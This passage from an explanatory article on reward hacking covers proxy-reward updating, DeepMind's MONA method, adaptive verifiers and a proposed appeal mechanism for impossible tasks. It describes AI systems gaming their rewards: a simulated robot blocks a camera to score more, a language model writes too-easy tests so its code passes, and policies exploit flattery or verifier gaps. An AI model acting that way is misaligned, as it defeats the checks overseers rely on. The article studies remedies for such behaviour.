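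This is good evidence for updating a proxy during training, which Marklund and colleagues had recommended on theoretical grounds. But it comes from only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and the expert was a language model. A human expert might be less consistent, or might miss the same flaw in every round, and then the loop would never correct it. The expert's score was also an imperfect measure of quality. When Ye and Benton trained directly on it for long enough, the policy's answers lost their variety, so the researchers had to choose by hand where to end the run. The 100% in the table is the score at the point they chose.

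### Rewarding approved steps

Some remedies change how a system learns from its reward. Anthropic's inoculation prompting, for example, leaves the reward unchanged but gives the model permission to cheat. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method that changes the reward, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA).

With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a multi-step plan that its designer doesn't understand, as long as the plan eventually leads to reward. Under MONA, each action receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's score for how useful the action is likely to be later, so rewards from later steps don't reinforce it.

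In one test, a simulated robot was supposed to push a single box into a hole. The robot earned a point for every box it pushed in, and the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. With ordinary training, the robot learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more. If blocking the camera raises the total from 1 point to 2, ordinary training reinforces the blocking move. Under MONA, that move earns only the overseer's score, which is low if the overseer sees no good reason for the move. The robot trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

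In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and it received a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training led the model to write tests that were too easy. MONA removed the incentive to do this because it didn't reward the test-writing step when the program later passed.

MONA adds information because the overseer judges every step. It also limits the policy to plans whose steps the overseer can recognise as useful, which hurts performance when the best plan looks strange. An overseer who followed Go convention would probably have given a low score to AlphaGo's 2016 move on the fifth line. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. If the overseer likes flattery, a single flattering answer still earns a high score.

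### Designs for better verifiers

Designers could also improve the verifier and give the model a legitimate way to object to a task. The two designs below are proposals, without experiments to show how well they work together.

The first is a verifier that changes during training. Helff and colleagues' better verifier closed one loophole they already knew about, but a policy can still learn to exploit whatever a fixed set of tests misses. An adaptive verifier would record past cheats, write new tests for each answer and search for likely weaknesses. The designer could also use several differently trained verifiers and choose among them at random, so that a trick that works on one of them would often fail.

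Such a verifier could come to reject good code because of a far-fetched reading of the instructions, and the policy would then learn to write excessively defensive programs. The verifier and the policy could also both come to ignore the same requirement, because there is no true reward to correct either of them.

The second design lets an agent appeal when it believes a task is impossible. In the July 2026 break-in, cheating was the only way to pass many of the tasks. Under this design, the agent could stop and submit evidence that someone else can check, such as the name of a missing file. A separate judge would rule on the appeal and pass difficult cases to a more expensive judge, with a person as the final judge. If the appeal succeeded, the designer would discard the episode so that training didn't punish the agent for failing an impossible task.

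Agents might appeal whenever a task was hard, so each appeal would include the agent's estimate of its chance of success. The agent would then lose points equal to the square of the difference between its estimate and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. It would lose the fewest points on average by giving an honest estimate. For example, if its real chance is 30%, it loses an average of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 points by reporting 30%, and 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.9² = 0.57 by reporting 90%.

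An agent could still avoid this penalty by never appealing. To prevent this, the designer would need to plant some tasks known to be impossible and penalise the agent for failing to report them. The agent might learn to recognise the planted tasks, so the designer would also have to check ordinary episodes at random.

Appeals would give the designer information about faulty tasks, which the agent often discovers first. They would add information about the goal only when the agent asked what an ambiguous instruction meant and a person answered. A company could start with a small trial, removing a necessary file from some solvable tasks and counting how often the agent reports the missing file, cheats, or complains about tasks that are merely difficult.
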